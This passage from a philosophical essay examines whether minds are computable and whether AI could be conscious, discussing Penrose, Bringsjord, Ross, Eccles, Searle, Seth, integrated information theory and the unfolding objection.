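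*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports a more direct experiment, which measured how far light energy absorbed by tubulin travels along a microtubule. It travelled 6.6 nanometres, and two anaesthetics cut this to 5.6 and 5.8. So anaesthetics do affect a process in microtubules that physicists describe with quantum theory. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin, whereas Orch OR needs a single superposition across billions of them in thousands of neurons. Another test would be whether the drugs that affect microtubules most are also the strongest anaesthetics. According to the critical review, only computer modelling has shown such a match so far.

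Positive results in all of these experiments would still leave open whether the brain uses non-computable physics, because anaesthetics could act on quantum states in microtubules even if every process there were computable.

### What an oracle would add

Aaronson disagreed with Penrose on nearly every step in 2016. He saw no compelling reason to believe that any physical process solves non-computable problems, and he expected quantum mechanics to keep passing its tests. He also deferred to neuroscientists, most of whom look to the connections between neurons rather than to microtubules. Even so, he credited Penrose, unlike almost every other sceptic about machine consciousness, with naming a physical property that would make brains different in kind from computers and recognising that known physics cannot supply it.

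Aaronson's deepest objection would apply even if Penrose found the non-computable physical law he is looking for. An oracle for the halting problem seems to Aaronson just as "robotic" as a Turing machine, and he does not see why giving the brain "a big hardware upgrade" would make consciousness any less mysterious.

Hameroff and Penrose assume that every collapse in the universe comes with a tiny element of experience, and that microtubules organise these elements into a mind. They do not derive experience from non-computability, and their assumption would work equally well if collapses were random or computable. They propose a non-computable law to explain mathematical understanding, so the case for it depends on the Gödelian argument.

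## Dualism: whether a non-physical mind would escape computation

Penrose needs new physics because he thinks that minds are physical and do something non-computable. A dualist can resolve the inconsistent triad differently, by agreeing that minds do something non-computable but denying that they are physical. This leaves physics as it is, with no need for non-computable collapses in microtubules. But it works only if a non-physical mind does things that no computer could simulate, and the claim that a mind is non-physical does not establish that it does.

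### Kinds of dualism

Dualism about the mind is the view that the mental and the physical are fundamentally different and that neither is a form of the other. Dualists disagree about what is non-physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* explains that a substance is a thing that has properties, as distinct from the properties themselves. Substance dualists think that the mind is a non-physical thing that thinks and feels. Descartes, the best known of them, thought that the essence of matter is to take up space and the essence of mind is to think.

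Property dualists think that a single thing, such as a brain, can have both physical and non-physical properties. Their usual example of a non-physical property is what pain feels like. They think a complete account of the atoms in a brain would leave this feeling out. This is a stronger claim than that physics has no word for pain. Physics has no word for hurricanes either, but each hurricane is just a mass of atoms obeying physical laws.

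Dualists also disagree about whether the mind affects the body. Interactionists think that mind and body affect each other, so a burn causes pain and the pain makes me pull my hand away. Epiphenomenalists think that brain events cause experiences but that experiences have no effect on anything physical. On their view, my brain moves my hand and the pain is a by-product.

The main reason for accepting epiphenomenalism is causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If closure is true, there seems to be nothing left for a non-physical mind to cause. Most interactionists reject closure, though a few answer that one event can have two sufficient causes. Koksvik (2006), in *In Defence of Interactionism*, argues that there is no credible evidence for closure. He also thinks epiphenomenalism has the incredible consequence that whether people's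 judgements about their experiences are justified would not depend on the experiences. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, offers epiphenomenalists a reply to this kind of objection. An experience may be part of the belief about it, in which case it does not need to cause the belief. He considers epiphenomenalism coherent but inelegant.

Causal closure is a different claim from computability. Nothing outside Penrose's imaginary universe interferes with it, so it is causally closed, but no Turing machine can always predict its next state. A physical world that is not causally closed could still be computable, because whatever interferes with it could do so in a computable way.

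### Bringsjord's argument from hypercomputation

Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist and logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, has an argument that goes directly from computability to substance dualism:

1. If persons are physical, they are their brains, perhaps together with the rest of the central nervous system.
2. Brains cannot process information in any way that is beyond Turing machines.
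3. Persons hypercompute, meaning that they do process information in ways beyond Turing machines.
4. So persons are not their brains, and therefore they are not physical.

The argument is valid. It shares Penrose's premise that people do something non-computable, but adds the premise that brains do only computable things. Its conclusion is therefore that the mind is not physical, whereas Penrose holds that it is.

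Bringsjord supports the claim that brains don't hypercompute by citing the agreement of most researchers in artificial intelligence and related fields. But many of them believe it partly because they think persons are their brains and see no sign that persons can outdo Turing machines. Convincing them that people hypercompute would therefore weaken their reasons for thinking that brains don't. The argument from physics gives better support because it doesn't depend on what people can do, but it assumes that no undiscovered law affects the brain, which Penrose denies.

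The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that persons hypercompute. In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, Bringsjord (2009) cites Descartes's prediction that machines would never use language as people do, or have the general reasoning ability that lets people cope with whatever happens. Bringsjord wrote that the prediction still stood. It looks much weaker now that computers hold fluent conversations on almost any subject. Even in 2009, the failures of existing machines were weak evidence about what any Turing machine could ever do.

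He also points out that people reason about functions no Turing machine can compute, and have developed a mathematics of hypercomputation. But reasoning about a function is different from computing its values. An ordinary computer can check the proof that no program solves the halting problem, even though the proof is about a non-computable function.

Trial-and-error machines, one of Bringsjord's own examples, illustrate the difference. Two logicians independently described them in 1965. Such a machine may change its answer a finite number of times, and only the last answer counts. It can solve the halting problem by the same method that approximates a non-computable number. It answers "runs forever" and changes this to "halts" if the program stops. Any laptop with enough memory could follow this procedure, but nobody watching it can tell in general whether its current answer is the last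 one. People can describe this machine and prove things about it without being able to do anything that a laptop can't.

In a 2006 paper, *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds*, Bringsjord and seven colleagues used the "busy beaver" function instead. For each number of internal states, this function gives the largest number of strokes that a Turing machine with that many states can leave on an initially blank tape before halting. No program can compute it for every number of states. The paper builds on Gödel's remark that the power of the human mind converges to infinity, and its argument is intended to be formidable but not conclusive.

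By 2024, people had found the values of the busy beaver function for machines with up to five states, with a lot of help from computers. Any finite list of values is computable, because a program can store it. To hypercompute the function, people would have to be able to extend the list without limit. That would take the equivalent of an oracle for the halting problem, so the argument that people can hypercompute it faces the same difficulty as Lucas's.

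Bringsjord later argued that the mind is non-physical without appealing to hypercomputation, as Mind Matters (2025) reports. Nobody can draw a perfect triangle, but we understand exactly what a triangle is. We also understand Quicksort, a method of sorting lists, as something distinct from any program that carries it out. Bringsjord says that these objects of thought are non-physical and concludes that whoever understands them must be non-physical too. This conclusion assumes that a thinker must be the same kind of thing as what it thinks about. Plato held something similar about the intellect and its objects, but the principle looks false in other cases, since people can think about cold things without being cold.

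### Ross on what a machine is doing

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), the philosopher James Ross argued that the intellect is non-physical, without claiming that people can solve any problem that machines can't. He argued that when people add, there is a definite fact that they are adding and not doing something else, but that no physical process is definite in this way. He concluded that adding, as people do it, is not a physical process.

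The case for the premise about physical processes comes from a function called "quus", which Saul Kripke defined in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* is their sum, and otherwise it is 5. Suppose nobody has ever entered a number above 56 into a certain calculator. Everything it has done fits quus as well as plus. Entering larger numbers doesn't settle which function it computes, because we can define another version of quus with a higher threshold. Ross's own version agrees with addition for 10⁴⁰ years and then gives an answer that is one too high.

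Ross concluded that a calculator only simulates adding, "the way puppets walk", as he put it in a later version of *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. He thought the same about chess. In his view, when the world champion Garry Kasparov played IBM's computer in 1996 and 1997, only Kasparov was playing chess, and no number of wins by the computer could change that.

One could object that people, too, may only simulate adding. Ross answered that anyone who says this must have a definite idea of the function that people fail to perform, and having that idea is itself a definite thought. He also thought the objection would make logic and mathematics impossible, since an argument is valid only if it has a definite form.

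One might also object that the calculator's circuits determine what it would do with numbers that nobody has entered. A circuit that checks for 57 is physically different from one that doesn't. But circuits overheat and wear out, so a complete physical account of what the calculator would do includes wrong answers. To call them wrong, we have to know what the calculator is meant to do. Feser's *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* follows Kripke in arguing that nothing in the machine's physical properties distinguishes a faulty adder from a working machine for some other function.

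The philosopher Peter Dillard gave a different reply in *Ross revisited* (2014). He argued that the example shows only that we cannot *know* from the physical facts which function someone is performing. There might still be a physical fact about it. He compared it to mitosis, in which a cell divides into two with the same chromosomes. We could define "schmitosis" as a process that matches mitosis for some huge number of divisions and then produces different chromosomes. No record of past divisions would rule out schmitosis, but nobody concludes that cell division is non-physical. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, answers that the problem is about meaning, and dividing cells don't mean anything.

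Feser is right about that difference, but a more serious problem for Ross is that Kripke's doubts were about minds as well as machines. If I think the words "I mean plus, not quus", someone can ask what I mean by "plus". Feser answers that this affects only sensations and mental images, which he considers bodily. He thinks the intellect is different and its thoughts have definite meanings. But if some states can simply have definite meanings, a materialist could say that some brain states do. Being non-physical does not explain how a state could have a definite meaning.

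Even if Ross is right, his argument does not show that the mind is non-computable. Addition is computable, and Ross accepted that machines may add more reliably than people. His argument supports something closer to the constitutive claim, but about thinking rather than experience. On this view, a machine could match every answer a person gives and still not be thinking.

### Non-physical minds that run on a computer

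Chalmers (1990), in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*, describes a world in which dualism is true and minds are computable. In his example, programmers build a simulated environment with its own laws of motion and put creatures in it whose thoughts and decisions come from a separate program, which does not follow those laws. Over many generations, the creatures become intelligent enough to study physics.

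The inhabitants of such a world would find regular laws governing rocks and rivers, and might assume that the same laws governed them. But if they opened up their own heads, they would find nothing that could think. Their movements would have causes they could never find inside their world, so its physics would not be causally closed. They could reasonably conclude that they had non-physical minds.

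Chalmers told the story to show that Descartes's kind of dualism is less outlandish than people suppose. The story also shows that a mind can be outside the physics of its world and still be entirely computable, because the minds of the creatures in it are computer programs.

To find out whether a particular kind of dualism goes beyond computation, we can ignore what the mind is made of and look at what it does to the brain. Any interacting mind has effects on the brain, and these depend on what has happened in the brain so far. We can therefore treat it as a map from the brain's history to the mind's next effect, leaving aside the question of what settles the mind's choices. If the brain's physics is computable, there are three possibilities:

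- **The map is computable.** One program can simulate the brain and another can calculate the mind's effects on it. Together they reproduce everything the person does, as in Chalmers's story.
- **The map gives only probabilities.** If the probabilities are computable, a computer with a source of random numbers can behave in ways that have the same statistics as the person's behaviour.
- **The map fixes each effect but is not computable.** The mind then works like an oracle, and no Turing machine could simulate the person in general.

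Dualism would make the behavioural claim true only in the last case, and the fact that a mind is non-physical gives no reason to expect that case. This is why Lucas and Bringsjord need their arguments about mathematical ability. If a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states, a finite table like Maudlin's could list every effect the mind might have in 200 years. The mind's effects could then be non-computable only for an idealised person with an unlimited lifetime.

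Property dualists often think that fixed "psychophysical" laws connect brain states with experiences. Chalmers compares them to the basic laws of physics, which also have no deeper explanation. If brain states produce experiences but experiences have no physical effects, as epiphenomenalists think, these laws change nothing physical. Every movement and every word could be computable, although the experiences would be non-physical. If experiences also affect the brain, the laws would change what brains do, but a computer could still simulate the result if the laws were computable. For example, Chalmers mentions a possible extra force associated with a mental field. Physicists would have to revise their theories to include one, but they have added forces before, and computers can work with the equations for all of those forces.

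The computer scientist Lance Fortnow defended a version of dualism in his blog post *Big Bots Don't Cry* (2025). He thinks memory, perception, reasoning and learning are largely computational, but that people also have something else, which he calls a soul for want of a better name. He thinks it gives them self-awareness, free will, emotions and desires. He can imagine a computer that does the equivalent of a baby's crying, but not one that needs to cry.

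Unlike Bringsjord, Fortnow treats reasoning as computational. His main argument is that a computation is a mathematical object, and no mathematical object can work out that it exists, whereas Descartes could. This seems to confuse a program with the running of it. An abstract program does nothing, but a computer running one is a physical thing, and the argument doesn't show that such a thing couldn't know that it exists. Fortnow acknowledges that he can't prove he has a soul or explain how it interacts with the brain. He doesn't say what the soul does to the brain, so his post leaves open which of the three possibilities he has in mind.

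He does not think AI models have souls or ever will, but dualism does not imply this either. In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Cutter argues that if humans have immaterial souls and someone builds an AI with general intelligence, we should give at least a middling probability to some future AI systems having souls too. One of his reasons is that any physical system whose structure would let it cooperate with a soul might have one.

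### Choosing among quantum outcomes

Interactionists must also explain how a non-physical mind could move matter. If the laws of physics were deterministic, any effect of the mind would break them. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for the results of measurements, so some interactionists have suggested that the mind chooses among results that the laws allow.

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from John Eccles, an Australian neurophysiologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1963. Eccles (1986), in *Do Mental Events Cause Neural Events*, reasoned that a non-material mind would have to act on the brain at its most subtle level. When an impulse reaches a synapse, it may or may not trigger the release of a packet of chemical signal, and Eccles thought the mind could change the probability of release. In *The effect of silent thinking on the cerebral cortex*, he compared the mind to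 a probability field in quantum mechanics, which has "neither mass nor energy" but can still have effects at tiny sites. Slight changes at many synapses might then add up to a decision.

If the mind really changes the probability, the change should show up in the frequencies. Suppose that physics gives a release a 50% chance and the mind raises this to 51%. In *n* independent trials, the observed frequency typically differs from the true probability by about one standard error, which for a 50% chance is 0.5/√n. Physicists usually require a difference of five standard errors before they announce a discovery. A bias of 0.01 reaches that when

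0.01 = 5 × 0.5/√n

so √n = 250 and n = 62,500. A synapse that received one impulse a second would get there in a little over 17 hours. In practice, the experimenters would also need to know the unbiased probability very accurately, and to rule out ordinary chemical changes that make a release more likely.

A mind that kept the frequencies right and controlled only the order of the results might still be detected. Quantum theory implies that when physicists repeatedly prepare the same state, the results are independent. If each impulse had an independent 50% chance of causing a release, about half the results would match the one before. If the mind instead made releases and failures alternate, exactly half of the impulses would still lead to a release, but no result would match the one before, and a short run would be enough to reveal the pattern.

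A cleverer mind could vary the bias. Suppose it raises the chance of a release to 51% when the person wants to move and lowers it to 49% when the person wants to keep still. If both wishes are equally common, the overall frequency is 50%. But if experimenters separate the trials by what the person wanted, the bias appears in each group, and 62,500 trials per group would reveal it at five standard errors. The mind could avoid detection by arranging the releases in a pattern that no one knows how to look for. Even so, for its choices to express what the person wants, the results must depend on those wants, and quantum theory does not allow for that dependence.

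Some writers accept this. *All-Possible-Worlds* (2017), a paper on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, argues that someone writing an article steers quantum outcomes in their own brain away from the probabilities given by the Born rule. On this account, the rule holds for systems that behave aimlessly, including a sleeping person's brain, but fails for purposeful action. This makes the proposal testable, at least in principle, but it also means that the mind acts outside the known laws of physics.

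Chalmers has become more sympathetic to interactionism because physicists have not agreed on what causes a quantum state to collapse, and one suggestion is that conscious observation does. Penrose holds the reverse, that collapse produces consciousness. If consciousness triggers collapse but the Born rule still fixes the probabilities, the mind has an effect without controlling the result. Chalmers says an interactionist could either hold that the mind acts non-randomly, contrary to the predictions of quantum theory, or accept a random role.

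The claim that the mind adds no energy also needs qualifying. Cucu (2020), in *Does Consciousness-Collapse Quantum Mechanics Facilitate Dualistic Mental Causation?*, discusses a particle in a superposition of two energies. A single collapse gives one energy or the other, so energy can be conserved only as an average over many trials. Suppose the two energies are 0 and 1 unit, with equal chances. The average is 0.5 before collapse and stays 0.5 over many unbiased collapses. But if the mind picks the higher energy 51% of the time, the average rises to 0.51, so the bias has added energy. It would add none if both results had the same energy, but Eccles would then need to show that the alternatives at a synapse have equal energy.

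The objection that a non-physical mind would violate energy conservation is less damaging to dualism than it might seem. In modern physics, energy conservation follows from the laws being the same at all times, and a mind that sometimes interfered would break that condition. Cucu therefore thinks interactionists should accept that energy is not always conserved in brains. He believes that non-physical minds cause irregularities too slight for us to detect. He thinks the harder problem is fitting such exceptions into any account of what laws of nature are.

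Detecting mental effects on physical probabilities would be very strong evidence for interactionism, but it would not show that the mind is non-computable. A computer can simulate a coin that lands heads 51% of the time as easily as a fair one. It can also simulate a coin whose bias depends on what someone wants, if it can work out what they want.

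## The view that behaviour is computable but experience is not made of computation

Lucas, Bringsjord and Penrose all argue that people can do something no computer could. Those who hold only the constitutive claim do not need to show that. They accept that a program could reproduce everything a brain does, and deny only that the program would feel anything.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts fourteen objections to consciousness in digital computers into three groups. Three objections are about what a system can do, including the objection that consciousness requires a non-computable ability. Four are about the steps by which a system works, and seven are about its physical make-up. The objections in the last two groups could all be right even if a computer matched every word and movement of a conscious person.

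People who hold that experience is not made of computation have to identify a property that brains have and simulations lack, and explain why experience depends on it. They also have to explain why people's reports of their experiences are evidence of that property, since a perfect simulation would give the same reports without having it.

### The Chinese Room

In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write replies as good as a native speaker's. He does what a computer running the same program would do, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

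Some critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. But the rulebook would be far longer than anyone could memorise, so it is hard to trust an intuition about what would happen if someone did. Other critics think the program needs a robot body, so that its symbols connect with things in the world. Searle answered that a camera would only give the man more symbols to work on, and Bishop and Nasuto (2026) endorse this answer in *From Maps to Metabolism*.

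Searle did not think consciousness required living tissue, and he allowed that a machine could think if it had "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". On this view, experience depends on some unspecified feature of how brains physically work. Until someone identifies those powers, nobody can check whether a computer has them.

### Whether symbols need an interpreter

In his Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he questioned that assumption, arguing that physics alone never makes anything a symbol, because a voltage counts as a 0 or a 1 only if someone treats it as one.

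Suppose a circuit has two inputs and one output, each at either 4 or 7 volts. The output is at 7 volts only when both inputs are. If 7 volts stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes "and". If 7 volts stands for 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same circuit computes "or". Nothing about the circuit makes one of these labellings the correct one. If experience consisted of computation in this sense, whether someone was in pain would depend on how an observer chose to label the voltages in their brain.

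Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that computation presupposes consciousness. He accepts that a transistor can settle into stable states on its own. But 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts are physically different, and he thinks only an agent, whom he calls the mapmaker, can decide that both count as the same symbol. One sequence of voltages could represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices, depending on the meanings the mapmaker assigns.

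He also thinks that the concepts a mapmaker attaches to symbols come from experience. In his view, nobody could assign a symbol to redness without having seen red. He concludes that experience has to exist before computation does, so computation cannot produce it. Adding sensors to the computer would not help, because somebody has to decide how the sensors turn temperatures or light into numbers.

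Lerchner is right that labels do not produce experience, but a computer goes through the same physical changes whether or not anyone interprets them. Those changes might be enough for experience even if we refuse to call them a computation, and the argument about labels does not rule that out.

Lerchner's other argument is that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner answers that experience in a living thing *is* a physical process, and so has physical effects. A functionalist can say the same about the organised activity in a chip. To show that the two cases differ, Lerchner has to say which physical process experience is. He mentions self-maintenance and energy regulation as candidates but doesn't choose between them, and says that we don't need a complete theory of consciousness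 to assess AI. His argument might show that a program could never be the *reason* a chip was conscious. But to conclude that the chip is not conscious, he would need to know which physical property matters and that the chip lacks it.

### Defining a computation without an interpreter

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree with Searle and Lerchner that labels are arbitrary, but deny that everything about a computation depends on labels. They set two requirements for any computational property that could matter to consciousness.

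The property must stay the same when someone renames the system's states. Being an "and" circuit does not, because swapping the labels makes it an "or" circuit. But under either labelling, the output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high, so that is a property of the circuit itself.

The property must also involve parts that affect one another, in a pattern that shows up when someone interferes with them. This excludes a film of a brain, since altering one frame does nothing to later frames. It also excludes the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss's example of a bucket of water, whose ripples might briefly match the steps of a brain's computation if labelled cleverly enough. If the brain had received a different input, its computation would have gone differently, but there is no reason why the labelled ripples would have changed to match.

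Scientists still have to decide where a system begins and ends, which quantities to track and which interventions to try. Bishop and Nasuto object that these choices depend on an observer, so the computation does too. Ma and Kanai answer that experiments can show such a choice to be wrong. If a theory describes a brain area by its firing rates, and raising those rates does not have the predicted effects, the description is bad. By contrast, no experiment could show that calling 7 volts "0" was a mistake.

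This seems a good answer. Doctors have to decide where the heart ends and the arteries begin, but the heart pumps blood whatever they decide. The level of detail is a harder problem, because we can describe a brain in terms of molecules, neurons or whole regions, and each description gives a different pattern of causes. Ma and Kanai suggest measuring which description best predicts the results of interventions, but they admit that several such measures exist, that these may give different results, and that the choice among them depends on what one thinks consciousness is.

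Their account therefore shows how a system could have a computation of its own, but leaves open which computations are conscious. They add that anyone who reserves the word "computation" for interpreted symbols may prefer another name for their view. Part of their dispute with Lerchner is therefore about the meaning of that word, and the rest is about whether a pattern of causes is enough for experience, whatever it occurs in.

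Lerchner thinks experience is not made of computation, and compares the brain to a leaf. A computer can simulate photosynthesis in perfect detail without making any glucose. Ma and Kanai reply that glucose is a particular chemical, so making it requires particular chemistry. Consciousness might too, or it might depend only on a pattern that many materials could share, and the leaf example does not show which.

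Kanai and Ma (2026) prove in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that if experience depends only on a system's own causal organisation, anything with the same organisation has the same experience, even if people call it a simulation. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, and they do not claim that an ordinary computer simulating a brain would have the brain's organisation. They argue that critics must say what a simulation lacks, rather than only observe that it is not the real thing.

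### Life

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life need not be based on carbon.

His case against computational functionalism is that brains do not separate software from hardware as computers do. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons but passes freely through cell membranes, so it is not confined to the connections between them. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so a model that treats their firing only as a signal is incomplete.

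Seth also makes an argument about energy, drawing on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal" computation. The same program gives the same results on different computers because the hardware constantly corrects small errors, which takes energy. Brains use very little energy, so Seth thinks any computations they perform probably depend on the particular tissue that performs them.

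When Seth says that continuous, random and chaotic processes are not Turing-computable, he means that a computer cannot reproduce them *exactly*. This is not a claim about non-computable physics, because computability requires only approximation to any requested accuracy, and he accepts that computers routinely approximate continuous and random processes. He finds the bold physical thesis unconvincing, but his view of consciousness doesn't depend on rejecting it. Even if metabolism were fully computable, a simulation of it would not keep anything alive.

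Seth has identified a property that simulations lack, but he still needs to show that experience depends on it. Every creature we are confident is conscious is alive, but each also has a nervous system that responds flexibly to its surroundings, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two explains consciousness. The facts about nitric oxide and self-protection show that a good model of the brain must include more than electrical signals, but not that a complete model would lack experience. Seth presents his arguments as reasons to doubt computational functionalism, not as a disproof, and *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) argues that consciousness is "more likely" a property of life than of computation.

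### Hybrid computation

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru accept that consciousness is a kind of computation but think digital computers perform the wrong kind. They call this view biological computationalism in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*.

Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* identifies two features that they think conscious systems need. One is that processes at different scales cannot be separated. Programmers can ignore the voltages in a chip, but a brain's molecules, cells and networks continually influence one another, which Malinkovic and Aru explain as a way of saving energy. The other is that brains combine discrete events, such as a neuron firing, with continuously varying quantities, such as the voltage along the neuron's branches.

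Both features are computable. A Turing machine can approximate continuous quantities, and it can keep track of many scales at once if it has enough time. Milinkovic and Aru therefore need to explain why performing a hybrid computation gives rise to experience when approximating it very closely does not. Neurons are noisy, so a small enough difference in voltage is lost in random variation and has no reliable effect on what the brain does. It would be surprising if such small differences determined whether anyone was conscious.

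The point about energy has a similar weakness. If someone's brain worked exactly as before but had unlimited energy, we would presumably expect them to stay conscious. Scarce energy may explain why brains evolved to work as they do, but that would not explain why working this way produces experience.

Milinkovic and Aru do not restrict consciousness to living things. According to Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, their view suggests that building a mind-like machine may require new kinds of physical system in which software and hardware are not separate layers.

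### Replacing neurons one by one

In 1995, Chalmers argued that experience depends on organisation, not material. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, and each chip responds to every input exactly as the original neuron would have. The person's behaviour never changes. If the finished silicon brain has no experiences, they must have disappeared at some point during the replacement.

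The experiences could have vanished all at once, but it is hard to believe that replacing one neuron out of a hundred billion would make that difference. If they faded instead, at some stage the person would see a washed-out pink where they used to see bright red, while sincerely insisting that red looked as bright as ever. Chalmers found it implausible that someone who was thinking clearly could be so wrong about their own experience. He concluded that the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original.

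In a companion argument, control of the person's body switches repeatedly between the brain and its silicon copy. If the two had different experiences, the person's experience might change between red and blue with every switch, and the person would never notice.

Seth reports a reply from the philosopher Ned Block, who thinks that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the material, it would change during the operation, and the person might not notice. Experiments on perception have shown that people can miss large changes in what they see. But people can usually see such a change once someone points it out, whereas Chalmers's patient would find no difference however carefully they compared the two colours.

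Others doubt that the chips are possible. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that silicon parts would inevitably behave differently from living ones because of metabolism, electric fields and the exact timing of signals. Rosa Cao, also a philosopher, points out that a silicon neuron would have to detect nitric oxide in more places than is feasible. Seth adds that we learn little from imagining devices that may be physically impossible.

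These are good reasons to think that nobody will ever perform the operation. They give the constitutive claim less support, because anyone who accepts that a computer could simulate the whole brain already accepts that something other than living tissue could produce the right outputs. If the objection is that no device could match a neuron even in principle, because neurons do something no Turing machine can approximate, then it is a claim about behaviour and requires the non-computable physics that the constitutive claim was meant to avoid.

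Lerchner's reply stays closer to the constitutive claim. He says chips that copy only a neuron's electrical firing preserve an abstract description of the brain but destroy the living process that produces experience. This is consistent, but he also wants experience to physically cause people's reports of it, and during the operation chips gradually take over producing those reports. Lerchner therefore has to accept that "I see bright red" could go from true to false while the person's words, memories and confidence stayed the same.

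### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is more precise about the property that matters. Its supporters start from features they think every experience has, such as unity, and look for corresponding physical properties. They conclude that a system is conscious to the extent that it has causal power over itself *as a whole*, beyond what its parts have separately. The system's integrated information measures this extra power, roughly by finding the division into parts that makes the least difference and calculating how much power would be lost.

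A network without loops scores zero, because its first units get all their input from outside and its last units affect nothing inside. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two small networks that show how systems with the same behaviour can score differently.

One system has four units, each of which is either +1 or −1. At every step, each unit takes the product of the other three, except that noise sometimes flips the result. Without noise, the first unit's value after two steps is the product of three copies of its original value and two copies of each other unit's original value. Because +1 and −1 both square to 1, the other units' values cancel and the first unit returns to its original value. With the noise levels in the paper, it does so about 57.8% of the time.

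The other network is a chain of three units, each passing an imperfect copy of its value to the next. If each copy is right 69.7% of the time, the last unit matches the first when both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578. Someone who could only set the input and read the output two steps later could not tell the two networks apart. Yet the first network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none.

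Under the theory, a computer that perfectly simulated a brain might therefore have almost no consciousness, because the physical causal structure of its chips differs from the brain's. But a silicon chip with the same causal structure as a network of neurons would be equally conscious, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains.

This view does not require non-computable physics. A program can calculate a small network's integrated information from the probabilities with which its units change state. The calculation would take far too long for a brain, but that is a practical limit.

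### The unfolding objection

The pair of networks is an example of a general result. Any network of *n* units that runs for *T* steps has a counterpart with no loops, *n*(*T* + 1) units and no integrated information. The counterpart has a separate copy of every unit for each moment, with connections from the copies for the moment before. A network with 10¹¹ units, roughly the number of neurons in a human brain, takes 3.6 million steps to run for an hour at one step per millisecond, so its counterpart would need about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ units.

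Doerig and colleagues used this in 2019 to argue that integrated information theory cannot be tested. Scientists judge whether someone is conscious mainly by what the person says and does, and the unfolded network would say and do the same things as the original. If we trust its reports, it is conscious and the theory is false, but if we don't, no report or behaviour could count against the theory. According to *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), the difficulty is that the physical process that supposedly generates consciousness need not correlate with any particular behaviour.

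Supporters of the theory accept the mathematics. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had already described a loop-free system whose behaviour was indistinguishable from a person's, and called it a "perfect" zombie. They also held that behaviour is a good first guide to consciousness in people and other evolved organisms. One reason is that brains have to fit inside skulls and run on food, so natural selection would favour loops over an unfolded network millions of times larger.

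*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) similarly argues that consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, not on what it does. It also notes that critics have challenged the premises of the unfolding argument on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds.

Kanai and Ma point out that scientists can examine more than behaviour. Their example is a machine with two registers, *x* and *y*, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* takes the old value of *x*, flipped if the input is 1. The machine's output is *x*. If someone holds *y* at 0, *x* stays at 0 from the next step on. The unfolded version has a separate *y* for every step, so holding one of them at 0 has only a limited effect, and an experimenter would have to hold all of them to get the same result. An experimenter who can set the registers can therefore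 distinguish two machines that otherwise give the same outputs.

This shows that having loops is a real physical difference, not just a matter of description. It does not show that the difference matters to consciousness, which Kanai and Ma deliberately leave open. So the unfolding objection shows more convincingly that the theory is hard to test than that it is false.

### Why the reports would match

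Every form of the constitutive claim faces the same difficulty. A person and a perfect simulation of that person both say "I am in pain". If Searle, Lerchner, Seth or Tononi is right, the person's report could be true while the simulation's is false.

This view is coherent. A recording of a witness describing a car crash contains the same words as the witness's statement, but only the witness saw the crash. We believe the witness because the crash caused the words. Similarly, someone could say that my pain causes my report of it, whereas the simulation gives the same report only because its program copies a brain like mine.

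This explains how identical reports could differ in truth, but it does not show which physical property experience depends on. Suppose it is metabolism. Metabolism affects what people say only through its effects on neurons, and anything else that had the same effects on neurons would produce the same words. Reports can therefore be evidence that experience goes with those effects, but not that it also needs metabolism.

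Experiments on people have the same limit. A general anaesthetic slows the brain's metabolism, reduces integration between its regions and disrupts whatever computations it performs, and any of these effects might explain the loss of consciousness. To separate these explanations, scientists would have to change the metabolism or the integration while leaving the computation exactly as it was. But then the person's reports would also stay the same, and nobody could tell from them whether the experience had changed.

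Most functionalists have a version of this problem too. A giant table of stored answers could give the same reports as a person, but Ma and Kanai deny that it would have the organisation consciousness needs. Functionalists who agree also have to explain why a difference inside the system matters when it doesn't change what the system says.

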